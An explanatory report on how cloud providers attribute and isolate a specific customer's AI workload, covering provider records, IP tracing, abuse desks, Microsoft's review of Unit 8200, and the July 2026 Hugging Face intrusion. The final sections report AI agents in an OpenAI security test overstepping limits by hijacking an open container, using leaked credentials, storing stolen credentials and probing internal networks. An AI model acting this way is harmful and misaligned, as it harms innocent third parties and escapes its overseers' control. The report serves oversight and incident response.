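# How cloud providers identify and isolate a specific customer's AI workload

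## What a provider must find out before it can stop an AI system

Many AI developers rent the computers their systems run on, for anything from seconds to months, from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of machines in its data centres over a network. If a system must be stopped because it is attacking other computers or its developer has lost control of it, the provider can cut off the machines it runs on, but someone must first work out which machines those are. Identifying a workload (any computing job a customer runs, such as training a model or serving its answers) means tracing it to particular machines and to the customer who rents them. Isolating it means cutting off those machines while every other customer's machines keep running.

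Writing on AI emergencies tends to start after the responder has found the system that must be stopped. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery, but leaves detection and verification out of scope. His containment measures range from targeted isolation, for the mildest class of incident, to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure for the worst. He sorts them by severity, but a responder who cannot identify the machines involved can use only the less targeted measures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the idea of an off switch assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, localise it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The problem is practical, since in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing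 broke into the AI company Hugging Face and also, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported, into the assets of a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

Knowing where chips are is of limited help, because their location doesn't show which customer is using them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that authorities must know the location of AI hardware to inspect it or shut it down, and that there is no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments. A shipment record shows which building a chip went to, but a provider may then give that chip to one customer in the morning and another in the afternoon. The provider itself keeps the record of who had the chip and when.

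### How rented computing is arranged

The usual definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) describes a shared pool of computers, storage and networks that customers can use on demand without dealing with the provider's staff. The provider assigns and reassigns the machines as demand changes and meters their use, typically to charge for it. Customers generally do not know exactly where their machines are, though they may be able to choose a country or data centre.

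Metering makes a workload easier to trace because it leaves records, but pooling makes it harder because an address or machine number identifies a customer only if the time of use is also known.

Suppose a company signs one contract with a provider and opens two accounts under it, one for research and one for its product. A *tenant* is a customer as the provider's systems represent it, either one account or a group of accounts under one contract. An engineer at the company requests a machine with eight *accelerators*, which are chips built for AI computation, usually graphics processors (GPUs). Her request goes to the *control plane*, the provider's systems that customers use to create, change and delete resources, and that log those requests. The control plane finds a physical machine with enough free capacity, called the *host*, and starts an *instance* on it, which is the machine the engineer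 has rented. A program on the host called the *hypervisor* runs the instance and separates it from other customers' instances. When the engineer deletes the instance an hour later, its local data is deleted too, and the provider can use the host for another customer. An instance that exists for only seconds to hours is *ephemeral*.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what providers could do to help regulate AI, explains that a provider's management software tracks which customer is using which resources, and that the provider bills on that basis. The provider can therefore reliably link an instance to an account. Linking the account to a person is much less reliable, because the *operator*, meaning the person, company or AI system that actually controls the workload, may not be named on the contract.

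### Four kinds of service

Mell and Grance sort cloud services by how much of the machine the customer controls. A customer who rents infrastructure chooses the operating system and all the software that runs on it, a customer who rents a platform supplies only an application, and a customer who rents software uses the provider's application. Customers run AI workloads in the cloud mostly through four products, which give them different amounts of control.

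| Service | What the customer controls | What the provider controls | What the provider can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Operating system, programs, data | Host, hypervisor, network | The instance, through the hypervisor or the network |
| Bare metal (a whole physical machine, with no provider hypervisor) | All software on the machine | Building, power, network | The machine's network connection or its power |
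| Serverless container | A program, packaged with what it needs to run | Everything beneath the program, including when and where it runs | The container, and the customer's ability to start more |
| Hosted model access by interface | The requests it sends to the model | The model and everything beneath it | The customer's access key |

A provider can isolate a bare-metal server more easily than it can observe the workload running on it. The provider still controls the network, as Heim and colleagues note, but has difficulty collecting detailed measurements such as how hard the accelerators' cores are working.

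Hosted model access differs from other workloads because many customers share the same model on the same accelerators. Switching off the machines would cut off all of them, so the provider must find the customer's API key instead. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that identity checks are harder here because schemes for checking customers were developed around large, identifiable companies that commit to long training jobs, whereas hosted models receive many small requests, often from programs. Heim and colleagues exclude these services from their study, so their fairly hopeful findings about what providers can verify may not apply to hosted models.

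One AI system can also use several of these services at once. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. A victim who traces an attack may therefore find a sandbox with no model on it, while the model runs on accelerators elsewhere, possibly at another provider. Cutting off the sandbox interrupts the attack but doesn't stop the model, which can resume once it has another sandbox.

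### From a clue to a quarantine

*Attribution* means identifying which tenant, and then which operator, is behind an observed activity. It can involve a chain of up to seven links, each of which can fail in its own way.

1. **A clue.** A victim complains, an alarm goes off, or an investigator finds an *indicator*, a piece of data such as an address, file hash or credential that marks activity as belonging to a known case. The clue may arrive days late or without an exact time.
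2. **An address or a credential.** The investigator extracts from the clue something the provider can look up, such as an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet) or a stolen access key. The address may belong to a relay that hides the machine behind it.
3. **An instance.** The provider checks which instance held that address at that moment. An ephemeral instance may be gone, and its address may already serve someone else.
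4. **An account.** The provider looks up which account created the instance. The account may belong to a reseller, whose own customers the provider has never heard of.
5. **An operator.** The provider compares names, payment details and login addresses to judge who controls the account. Customers can falsify much of this information, and a thief can use an honest customer's account.
6. **The operator's other accounts.** The provider searches for accounts that share a card, a device or a habit with the one it has found. A careful operator shares nothing between accounts, or keeps the others with a different provider.
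7. **Quarantine.** The provider cuts the instances off from networks and credentials while keeping their disks and memory for examination. A provider that simply deletes them destroys the evidence, and one that misses a few leaves the system running.

A provider can trace an address to an account through a series of lookups in its own records, if those records still exist. Identifying the operator and the operator's other accounts requires judgement, which can be wrong.

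An investigation can start with an instance or an account. An unusual pattern in *telemetry* (measurements of how machines behave, such as power draw or traffic volume) leads to an instance. A stolen key leads to an account, and the provider must then list every instance that account has started. This step is easy to forget, but a large training job can occupy thousands of machines, and the one that revealed the system may be the least important.

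### Which customer, what computation, which AI system

A provider may need to find out which customer is running a workload, what kind of computation it is, and whether it is one particular AI system. Discussions of shutdown often fail to distinguish these questions, even though answering one may not help answer the others.

Heim and colleagues judge it likely feasible for providers to verify who a customer is, given a rigorous process and a focus on customers who use very large amounts of computing. They also consider it likely feasible to tell large-scale training apart from large-scale inference (the running of a finished model), mostly from data that providers already collect. When they wrote in 2024, providers could not verify which model a customer was running without looking at the customer's code or data.

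They reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. Revoking an account's access is highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. Stopping one particular model wherever it runs was again judged impossible without seeing code or data. In practice, before a provider can stop a given AI system, someone has to identify the accounts or instances it runs on. If nobody can say which instances are running it, the provider must choose between shutting down everything in the account, including legitimate work, and letting the system run.

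The confidence about identifying customers assumes that few are large enough to train a leading model, so a provider can investigate each one. But running a finished model can take far less hardware than training it did, so a system that needs stopping could be running among many ordinary customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also reports that nobody has systematically tested how accurately existing methods recognise the kind of computation when customers deliberately disguise their work.

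Even a provider that could recognise a model would still have to find the copy that is doing harm. If the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define it) are public, anyone can download it, and hundreds of customers may be running it lawfully.

Tying a named AI system to a named host is difficult largely because it takes information from both the provider and the customer. The provider can see who pays for a workload, which hosts and accelerators are busy, and how much traffic flows and where it goes. The customer knows the code, the data, the model's name and, if it has kept logs, what the model did. Providers by design do not normally inspect any of this. According to Heim and colleagues, they will not access customer data without permission unless the health of the cluster requires it or the law compels them. The customer usually cannot tell which physical machine its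 workload is on or who else is using that machine.

### How much help the provider gets

A provider's task is easiest when the developer cooperates, because the developer knows its own accounts, can read its own logs, and can often stop the system without the provider. Policy proposals tend to assume this cooperation. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced models to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an OpenAI plan in which an AI monitor reads the reasoning that an agent writes out as it works and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

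A willing developer can still fail to recognise its own system. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it too was affected. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the agents were its own. Nobody was hiding anything from the provider during those four days, but no customer knew enough to tell it what to switch off. Cooperation is also harder to verify where the developer runs its own data centres, because the customer and the provider are the same company, and Heim and colleagues warn that the two may have an incentive to collude.

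A hijacked account is a harder case because the tenant is honest and has passed any identity check the provider makes, but somebody else is operating the workload. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* describes a variant in which nobody needed to steal a password. A customer had published an application that ran code for anyone on the internet without a login, and the agent used it, so the provider, customer and operator were three separate parties. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the company's platform and isolation systems held. This is the company's own account, but it fits the general pattern, since from the provider's side a customer's container was running code as usual. Once someone reaches the honest tenant, it can help greatly by identifying which activity is not its own. It also stands to lose its service if the provider suspends the whole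 account.

The hardest case is an operator who hides what it is running. Any fact the customer supplies may be false, and the customer may design the workload itself to mislead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant who disguises training as other work to fool the provider from a data centre owner who hides training from an outside regulator. The owner is in theory harder to monitor, because it controls all the software on the machines. The tenant, however, can split one job among several providers so that each sees only an unremarkable piece, and if one provider turns it away, it can move to another provider or another country.

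Heim and colleagues suggest vetting a well-resourced operator of this kind with the checks that banks apply to high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on whoever ultimately owns the customer. The provider should run these checks before it gives a customer access to a large cluster, because once an incident has begun, it has to work largely with the records it already holds.

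## What providers record about customers without reading their data

Cloud providers keep records mainly to send correct bills, keep machines working and catch fraud. Heim and colleagues listed these records in March 2024, using interviews with large and small companies and the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They found that providers already collected customer details, billing data and measurements of whole clusters of machines. Some also collected detailed measurements of single machines, and only the customer's code and data were normally off limits.

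### The records, class by class

To open an account, a customer usually gives a name, an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, and sometimes a tax number or a government identity document. Each login adds an IP address, a time, a location and a device type. The identity and payment records point to whoever opened the account or pays for it, who may not be the operator. These details may also be getting easier to fake. Heim and colleagues noted that websites already offered photographs of fake identity documents, which the sites claimed to make with neural networks.

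Control-plane logs are harder to fake, since a provider must know what a customer asked for to supply it. A typical entry gives the time, the credential, the address the request came from and the resource requested. A customer who requests tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. But the log covers only requests to the provider. An investigator can learn from it that one access key started forty machines at three in the morning, but not what anyone then did on them or whether the key was stolen.

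Customers also label their resources, and may name a machine after the model it runs. Providers can treat these labels differently from files. The terms of AWS China, the Chinese service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), cover resource identifiers and metadata tags separately from customer content. They also define a category of usage data that is tied to an account but is not content. Labels can save an investigator hours, but a customer who wants to hide a workload can choose uninformative ones.

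A placement record shows which host and accelerators ran an instance and when, but not what the instance was for. An investigator can use it to trace a suspicious host to an account, or to list every host an account used. Small virtual machines often share a host, so an alarm about one host may concern any of several customers. The largest AI jobs are easier to attribute because they generally run on machines dedicated to one customer.

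Network flow records list the two addresses, the time and the number of bytes for each connection, but not the data sent. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI accelerators, offers customers a live view of traffic between each of their machines and outside addresses, and gives sources of model weights as an example of such addresses. An investigator could use such records to establish that a machine downloaded several hundred gigabytes from a site that hosts models, or that it contacted a victim during an attack. The records would not identify the model or the commands sent to the victim, and if the customer used a relay, they would show the relay's address instead of the destination's. Heavy, regular traffic between machines inside the data centre suggests that they are working on the same job, which helps an investigator who has found one of them to find the rest.

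Because providers charge for storage by volume, they know how much each account holds, in which region, and when the amount jumped. They also know which *image*, or packaged copy of a disk, each instance started from. If it was a standard image from the provider's catalogue, an investigator can determine what operating system and tools the machine began with. For a custom image, the provider may have only an identifier, a size and a date. A file of model weights is hard to distinguish from any other large file using these records.

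Engineers use hardware health readings to find failing parts. CoreWeave advertises temperature and power readings for individual accelerators, which customers get without any set-up. These readings show how hard and how steadily the chips were working, which gives some basis for inferring the type of computation. A provider could learn more by counting how many calculations a chip performs at each level of numerical precision, which would help separate AI from most scientific computing. Heim and colleagues describe this much monitoring of a single customer as unusual, however, and say the terms of service would have to set it out clearly. They also judged it impossible in 2024 to watch for changes to a model's weights in memory, which would be a direct sign of training. A customer can distort many of these readings by running its job inefficiently, but this gets expensive on a large cluster.

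The 2024 inventory has no class for correspondence, which includes sales negotiations, contracts, support tickets and the provider's internal messages about a customer. These may be the only records in which anyone states the customer's purpose. A company that wants thousands of accelerators has probably discussed its plans with a salesperson, but its account may be untrue, and the salesperson may not pass it on. A customer who signs up with a card and never asks for help leaves almost no correspondence.

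### What the type of service changes

How much of this information a provider collects depends on what it rents out. The table shows what providers usually collect for each of the four kinds of service.

| Service | Usage the provider records | Behaviour it can measure | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Account, size of instance, hours, host | Traffic, storage volume, power, and processor use through the hypervisor | Stays in the instance, where the provider does not normally look |
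| Bare metal | Account, machine, hours | Traffic and power; accelerator use only with monitoring software on the machine | Stays on the machine, where the provider does not normally look |
| Serverless container | Account, package used, start and end of each run | Processor and memory use per run, traffic | The provider stores and runs the package but does not normally inspect it |
| Hosted model | Account or access key, model called, time and size of each request | Requests per customer; load on accelerators that many customers share | Prompts and answers pass through the provider's own software |

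When a customer's operating system reaches the hardware through a hypervisor, the provider can measure the processor time and memory an instance uses, and can pause the instance. On bare metal, the customer's operating system accesses the hardware directly. The provider can still meter the electricity and count traffic at the network switch, but accelerator use is hard to measure because the customer is responsible for all the software on the machine.

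Some current products avoid this problem. CoreWeave runs Kubernetes, a program that distributes work over many machines, directly on bare metal, and combines hardware readings with information about each job. It promises customers the same view of performance that its own staff have. So a provider can still monitor workloads without a hypervisor if monitoring software runs on the machine, though a customer who controls everything on the machine could remove that software.

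Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS instead uses its Nitro System, which underlies all its modern instances, to move virtualisation and storage work onto purpose-built hardware. A provider with such hardware should be able to keep counting a machine's storage traffic whatever software the customer installs on the main processors.

A customer using a hosted model sends its prompts to the provider, whose software needs them to run the model. If the customer instead rents a machine and runs its own model, the prompts go to the customer's program, usually encrypted on the way, and the provider only carries the traffic. A hosted-model provider can therefore search for a particular request, if it kept the text and its rules allow the search. It can't observe what happens to the answer afterwards, when an agent's tools may act on it in a sandbox at another provider.

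### Why providers do not look inside

Contracts bar most providers from reading customer content at will, and some have also removed the means of doing so. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro host or read an instance's memory or encrypted disks. Staff who maintain a host can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and audits, and none gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes AWS as saying the protection also covers data sent to GPUs and Amazon's own accelerators.

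AWS has also put the commitment into its contracts. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reproduces a clause in the service terms under which AWS staff have no access to customer content on Nitro instances. In a presentation, AWS (2026) calls the restriction legally binding and reports that NCC Group, a security firm, affirmed its claims about Nitro in a 2023 review. For its services in general, AWS prohibits staff from accessing customer data remotely but allows exceptions.

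In an emergency, managers can waive a policy against reading customer data, and a court may override one, but neither can use access that the system doesn't provide. If AWS's description is right, its engineers could not read the memory of a Nitro instance to check which AI system was running on it, however urgent the reason.

Providers have good reasons to limit their own access to customer data and their use of it. Customers store trade secrets on these machines, including valuable model weights, and an employee without access can't steal them or give them to a fraudster. Large providers also sell AI products that compete with their customers' products, so the AWS China terms bar the provider from using either customer content or account-level usage data to compete with the customer.

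Government access to customer data is another concern. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that technical barriers could stop governments from compelling providers to hand over sensitive data. A foreign customer may trust such a barrier more than an American company's promise.

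In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argue that a provider seldom needs to see the content of a customer's data. They were addressing the US Commerce Department, which was considering how export controls on AI chips should treat rented computing. They point out that providers already measure each customer's usage for billing and can restrict or shut off access at any stage. In their view, controls based on this usage data require no sacrifice of privacy.

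This is convincing for their purpose of finding customers who use very large amounts of computing and restricting the dangerous ones. It is much weaker for determining what a workload is doing, because two customers with identical bills can be running entirely different systems. Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data, and that privacy law may require a separate legal basis before a provider uses personal information for a new purpose.

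### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military customer

In 2025 Microsoft had to investigate a customer while following its own rule against reading customers' content. On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A later Guardian report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes in a data centre in the Netherlands.

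Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents. In May it said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). It also said it could not see software that customers run on their own servers, or the ministry's work in other companies' clouds. It opened a second review on 15 August because the Guardian's allegations were more precise, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm.

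In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the reviewers had used business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said that Microsoft had at no point accessed the ministry's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions covering certain storage and AI services, and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

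The announcement came 50 days after the Guardian's article and 41 days after the second review began. The Irish Examiner reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials of its findings late the week before. Legal and commercial inquiry presumably took up most of those weeks, and Smith does not say how long it took to disable the subscriptions. The case is therefore a poor guide to how fast a provider can act in an emergency, especially as Microsoft knew from the start who the customer was.

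The Irish Examiner reports that the customer, Unit 8200, appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli military officials who said that the unit had backed up the data before it lost access, and that the loss did no operational damage.

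Microsoft's records were consistent with the allegation, but they could not establish that the stored files were phone calls. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly put Israeli military data in the Netherlands at 11,500 terabytes, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. Smith credited the Guardian with having sources whose information Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. The spring review, which lacked that information, had found no violation. Business records seem to have been more useful for checking a specific claim than for discovering the problem.

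Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington's completed work did not change the factual findings, and that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The Decoder points out that it is still unresolved what the files contained and how the military used them. Its article also cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's activities. If local staff withheld information, the correspondence that reviewers relied on would also have been incomplete. Microsoft has since added a way for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously.

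Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli military's Azure subscriptions, but AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that the company would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of the hundreds of others it controlled. Without reading content, Microsoft would have to detect such a move from signs like a sudden rise in another subscription's storage or AI use.

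## Tracing an IP address or an abuse report to a customer

Microsoft's reviewers knew from the start whose records to open, but the victim of an attack usually has only an IP address, a time and perhaps a port from its server's log. A port is a number that distinguishes one connection from others at the same address. The victim can use public records to identify the provider, but only the provider can trace the address to a machine and an account.

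### From a log line to an account

Five regional registries record which organisation holds each block of internet addresses. Anyone can search these records, which normally include an email address for complaints, and the large cloud providers also publish lists of their own addresses. A registry entry can point to the wrong company because organisations can bring their own addresses into a cloud, as Pauley notes in *Cloud Squatting*, a plain-language guide to the risks of reused addresses. The registry may then name the organisation although the machine is in the provider's data centre. A victim of abuse can check by looking up which network announces the address to the rest of the internet, since that network receives traffic sent to the address.

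The complaint then goes to the provider's *abuse desk*, the team that handles reports of misconduct by customers. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) explains how the desk can match an address to a customer. A cloud machine typically has a private address that works only inside the provider's network, and the provider translates it into a public address for internet traffic. Because the provider does the translation, a customer cannot forge its public address, and the provider can see centrally who holds each address.

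The abuse desk can trace the public address to the private one, then to the network interface (the machine's virtual network card), the instance and the account that created it. Each of these links has a start and end time, so the desk looks for the assignment of the public address that was in effect during the attack. If the reported time is correct and the records are complete, only one customer will match, because two customers never hold the same public address at once.

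A usable report gives the desk enough to make this lookup and then to check it.

| What the report should contain | What the abuse desk does with it |
|---|---|
| The attacking address | Finds every customer who has held it |
| The time to the second, the time zone, and whether the victim's clock was synchronised | Picks the customer who held it during the attack |
| The attacking port and the protocol | Separates customers who share one outgoing address |
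| The victim's own address and port | Searches the provider's flow records for a connection between the two machines |
| The original log lines | Judges whether this was an attack, and catches copying errors |
| Credentials, hostnames, file hashes or account names the attacker left behind | Looks for the customer another way if the address leads nowhere |
| Whether the attack is still going on, and whom to call | Decides how urgent it is |

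Victims often leave the source port out of abuse reports because many web servers do not log it by default. By the time the provider's abuse desk asks for the port, it is too late to record it.

Serious abuse reports are also hard to find when victims report every unexpected connection, because much of that traffic is harmless or trivial. For *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026), Kempen, Mok and colleagues placed 336 machines with five cloud providers in April 2025 and had them listen without replying. In a little over two weeks, the machines received about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known services, such as Shodan and Censys, that survey the whole internet. Much of the scanning came from other clouds. Among the thousand networks that sent the most scanners, hosting companies accounted for 82.6% of them.

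### Addresses that change hands

IPv4 addresses, the older and still dominant type, are scarce, so providers reuse them. According to Pauley and colleagues, AWS picks a free address more or less at random, after waiting 30 minutes from when the last customer released it. Earlier studies they cite found that Microsoft's and Google's clouds also appear to choose at random.

For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Pauley's group rented more than 3 million servers in one AWS region over 101 days from March 2021 and recorded the traffic each received. AWS assigned the servers 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the region's available pool, so the group received each of those addresses twice on average. The servers also received more than 5 million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions and people's locations,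 because earlier customers had given up addresses without updating everything that used them. The group found 5,446 domain names that it could have exploited for the same reason.

The researchers caused much of this turnover themselves by starting about 30,000 servers a day, so the figures do not measure how often customers normally replace one another. They are better evidence of how long outside references to an address remain after it passes to another customer. An investigator who looks up a domain's address and asks the provider who is using it may get the name of a customer with no connection to the domain.

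Traffic to an address is similarly weak evidence about its current holder. Kempen and colleagues kept the same addresses throughout their measurement, and average traffic per address fell by about a fifth, which they attribute partly to traffic meant for previous customers tapering off. The decline was clear at AWS. At Vultr, a smaller provider, it came mainly from one outside network that sent traffic in bursts, and at the other three providers the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers expect an address that once hosted a popular service to receive stray traffic for much longer than average. If infected computers keep contacting an address, the person who controls them may have given up the address weeks ago.

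Servers that run AI models often change addresses too. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own or rented machines. Of 152,137 addresses seen over about a year, 26.4% appeared on only one day and 4.4% appeared on 180 days or more. The median address lasted five days. These figures probably overstate how many servers shut down, since an address also drops out of the survey when the owner moves the server to another address or closes it to the public.

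#### A clock error that names the wrong customer

Suppose a provider leaves every address idle for at least 30 minutes between customers, as AWS does, and has these records for the address 203.0.113.40 on a July afternoon:

| Time (UTC) | Holder |
|---|---|
| 13:10 to 14:05 | Customer A |
| 14:05 to 14:41 | Nobody |
| 14:41 to 18:00 | Customer B |

A missing time zone in an abuse report can lead a provider to suspend the wrong customer. Suppose customer A's machine attacks a server in London at 14:02 UTC, A deletes the machine at 14:05, and the provider then gives its IP address to customer B. The server's clock is set to British Summer Time, an hour ahead of UTC, so it logs the attack at 15:02, without a time zone. The victim copies that time into its report. The provider's abuse desk reads it as UTC, finds that B held the address at 15:02, and suspends B's machine for A's attack.

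If the server's clock had been only ten minutes fast, the log would have shown 14:12, when nobody held the address, and the desk would have known the time was wrong. If a provider leaves each address idle for at least *g* minutes between customers, a clock must be wrong by more than *g* minutes to place an attack in another customer's period. With a 30-minute wait, ordinary clock drift is unlikely to lead the desk to the wrong customer, but a missing time zone easily can, since most time zones differ from UTC by an hour or more.

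The desk can catch the mistake if it still has the flow records, which would contain a connection to the London server from A's machine at 14:02 but none from B's at 15:02. This check works only if the victim has supplied its own address.

#### Handing out addresses differently

A provider could also reduce such mistakes by changing how it chooses which addresses to reassign. Pauley and colleagues simulated several policies, including giving out the address that has been idle longest and returning an address to its last customer whenever possible. Their own proposal, IP scan segmentation, also tracks how long each customer tends to keep addresses, and gives customers who keep them briefly the addresses that others kept briefly.

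Scan segmentation is designed to stop attackers who use many accounts to collect addresses. In simulation, it cut their success by 83.8% compared with the policies providers use now. That result is about collecting addresses and is little direct evidence about tracing. Still, any policy that tends to return an address to its last holder should help an abuse desk, because a report with the wrong time would more often lead to the same customer anyway. One possible drawback of scan segmentation is that short-lived machines, already the hardest to trace, would pass addresses mostly among themselves.

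The simulated attacker in the single-account version of the test held 60 addresses at a time for ten minutes each, or 360 an hour. Blocking addresses would barely slow an attacker like this, and each block would also affect the next customer to receive that address. To stop the attack, a provider has to act on the instance or the account.

To avoid some of the confusion, Pauley recommends that customers reserve addresses, which they then keep until they explicitly release them, or use the newer IPv6 addresses, which are so plentiful that providers never need to reuse them. Unlike honest companies, customers who expect complaints have no good reason to do either.

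### Many users behind one address

A machine that only makes outgoing connections does not need its own public address. Many such machines can share one public address through a *gateway*, which gives each connection its own port. If the gateway serves a single customer, its address identifies the account but not the machine. If the provider runs one gateway for many customers, as it may for serverless containers, the address identifies only the provider. The desk then needs the gateway's log of which port it gave to which machine. The half-hour margin also no longer applies, because a gateway can give a port to another machine soon after a connection closes.

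*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common large-scale sharing of IP addresses is across the internet. The researchers used logs from a large content delivery network, a company that serves web content from machines close to the reader. Requests from many households together follow a smooth daily curve, while one household's requests rise and fall erratically, so the researchers looked for single addresses with a smooth curve. To test the method, they combined traffic from known single households and found that the curve was reliably smooth enough with about 75 of them.

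In a week of July 2025, fewer than 2% of active addresses met the test, but they produced over 40% of the traffic. The share of IPv4 traffic from such addresses rose from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025. Most of this traffic came from home and mobile internet companies, but 14% came from clouds. The researchers classified 81% of the cloud traffic as probably coming from proxies, which pass on other people's traffic, because the requests came from several different browsers or apps. They call this method of separating proxies from automated programs oversimplified.

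Some of the remaining cloud traffic came from programs that act on a person's request, including AI search services that visit websites to answer a question. A website that complains about such a visit can identify the AI company from the address, but not the user who prompted it. The method may also miss addresses shared by AI agents, the sharing that matters most here. Agents that work around the clock have no daily rhythm, so an address shared by a thousand of them might not meet the test.

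When an address belongs to a proxy, the abuse desk can trace it correctly and still reach only the proxy company, which is the tenant. The desk must then ask the company who was using the service, and the company may not have recorded this. Moving to IPv6 would not help. Hsu and colleagues found that a single provider produced 37% of the massively shared IPv6 traffic from clouds, and that all the addresses involved belonged to one popular anonymising service.

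A hijacked customer is also an intermediary, but doesn't know it. The provider may be able to trace one step further back by examining the connections that reached the hijacked machine shortly before each outgoing attack. If their timing and size match, the provider has the address of the machine that was controlling the hijacked one. That machine may be another relay at another provider, and tracing it further requires a report to that provider's abuse desk. The attacker can also post commands on a public website for the hijacked machine to retrieve, in which case there is no incoming connection to find.

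### How fast an abuse desk has to be

When a system is still doing harm, the most important response time is how long the provider takes to isolate the machine after receiving a complaint. A provider's stated response time may instead measure, for example, how soon it acknowledged the complaint or forwarded it to the customer. Forwarding makes sense if the customer is a victim of hijacking and will want to fix the problem, but it gives a warning to a customer who is the attacker. Comparable figures for the large cloud providers are scarce, so a ranking of their abuse desks would be mostly guesswork.

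Half of the Ollama addresses lasted five days or less, so an abuse desk that took a week to act on a complaint about such a server would often find nothing at the address. The desk could still identify the account if the assignment records had not expired. The investigator's main loss would be the machine itself, with whatever was in its memory and on its local disk.

### Tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

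In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the visible evidence pointed to people who were not involved. OpenAI's technical report dates the start of the relay to 9 July at 08:30 UTC, when an agent in one of OpenAI's security tests first ran its own code in a container at Modal. The container belonged to a Modal customer who had left an application open to anyone on the internet. The agents used the container to forward requests, query other companies' services and publish results. If an investigator had given Modal the container's address, Modal could have answered accurately and still named this customer.

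The agents also used a leaked credential to get into someone else's account at Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages. From 9 to 13 July, they kept stolen credentials and attack files in that account. Like Modal's customer, the account's owner was not involved, so tracing the files would have led to another innocent party.

Hugging Face had unusually good evidence of what the attacker did because, while fighting off the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agent's logs from the Modal container and compared them with its own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The earliest came six hours before the time OpenAI gives for the first code run in the container. This may be because the recovered actions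 include submissions to the test application as well as commands.

Hugging Face used AI models to read so many actions quickly. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

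Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and thousands of automated actions, but did not identify the operator. The company still did not know which model had driven the actions, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one that anyone could download. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

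OpenAI's written report says it enquired as a worried customer the next day, but Willison's timeline, which follows a talk by OpenAI, lists the enquiry under 16 July. The victim and the operator were now in touch, but neither knew the other's role.

OpenAI had already received warnings about its agents, though not about Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the company's internal research network. Staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After a related failure on 4 July, they took the affected server offline. The tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the intrusion. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

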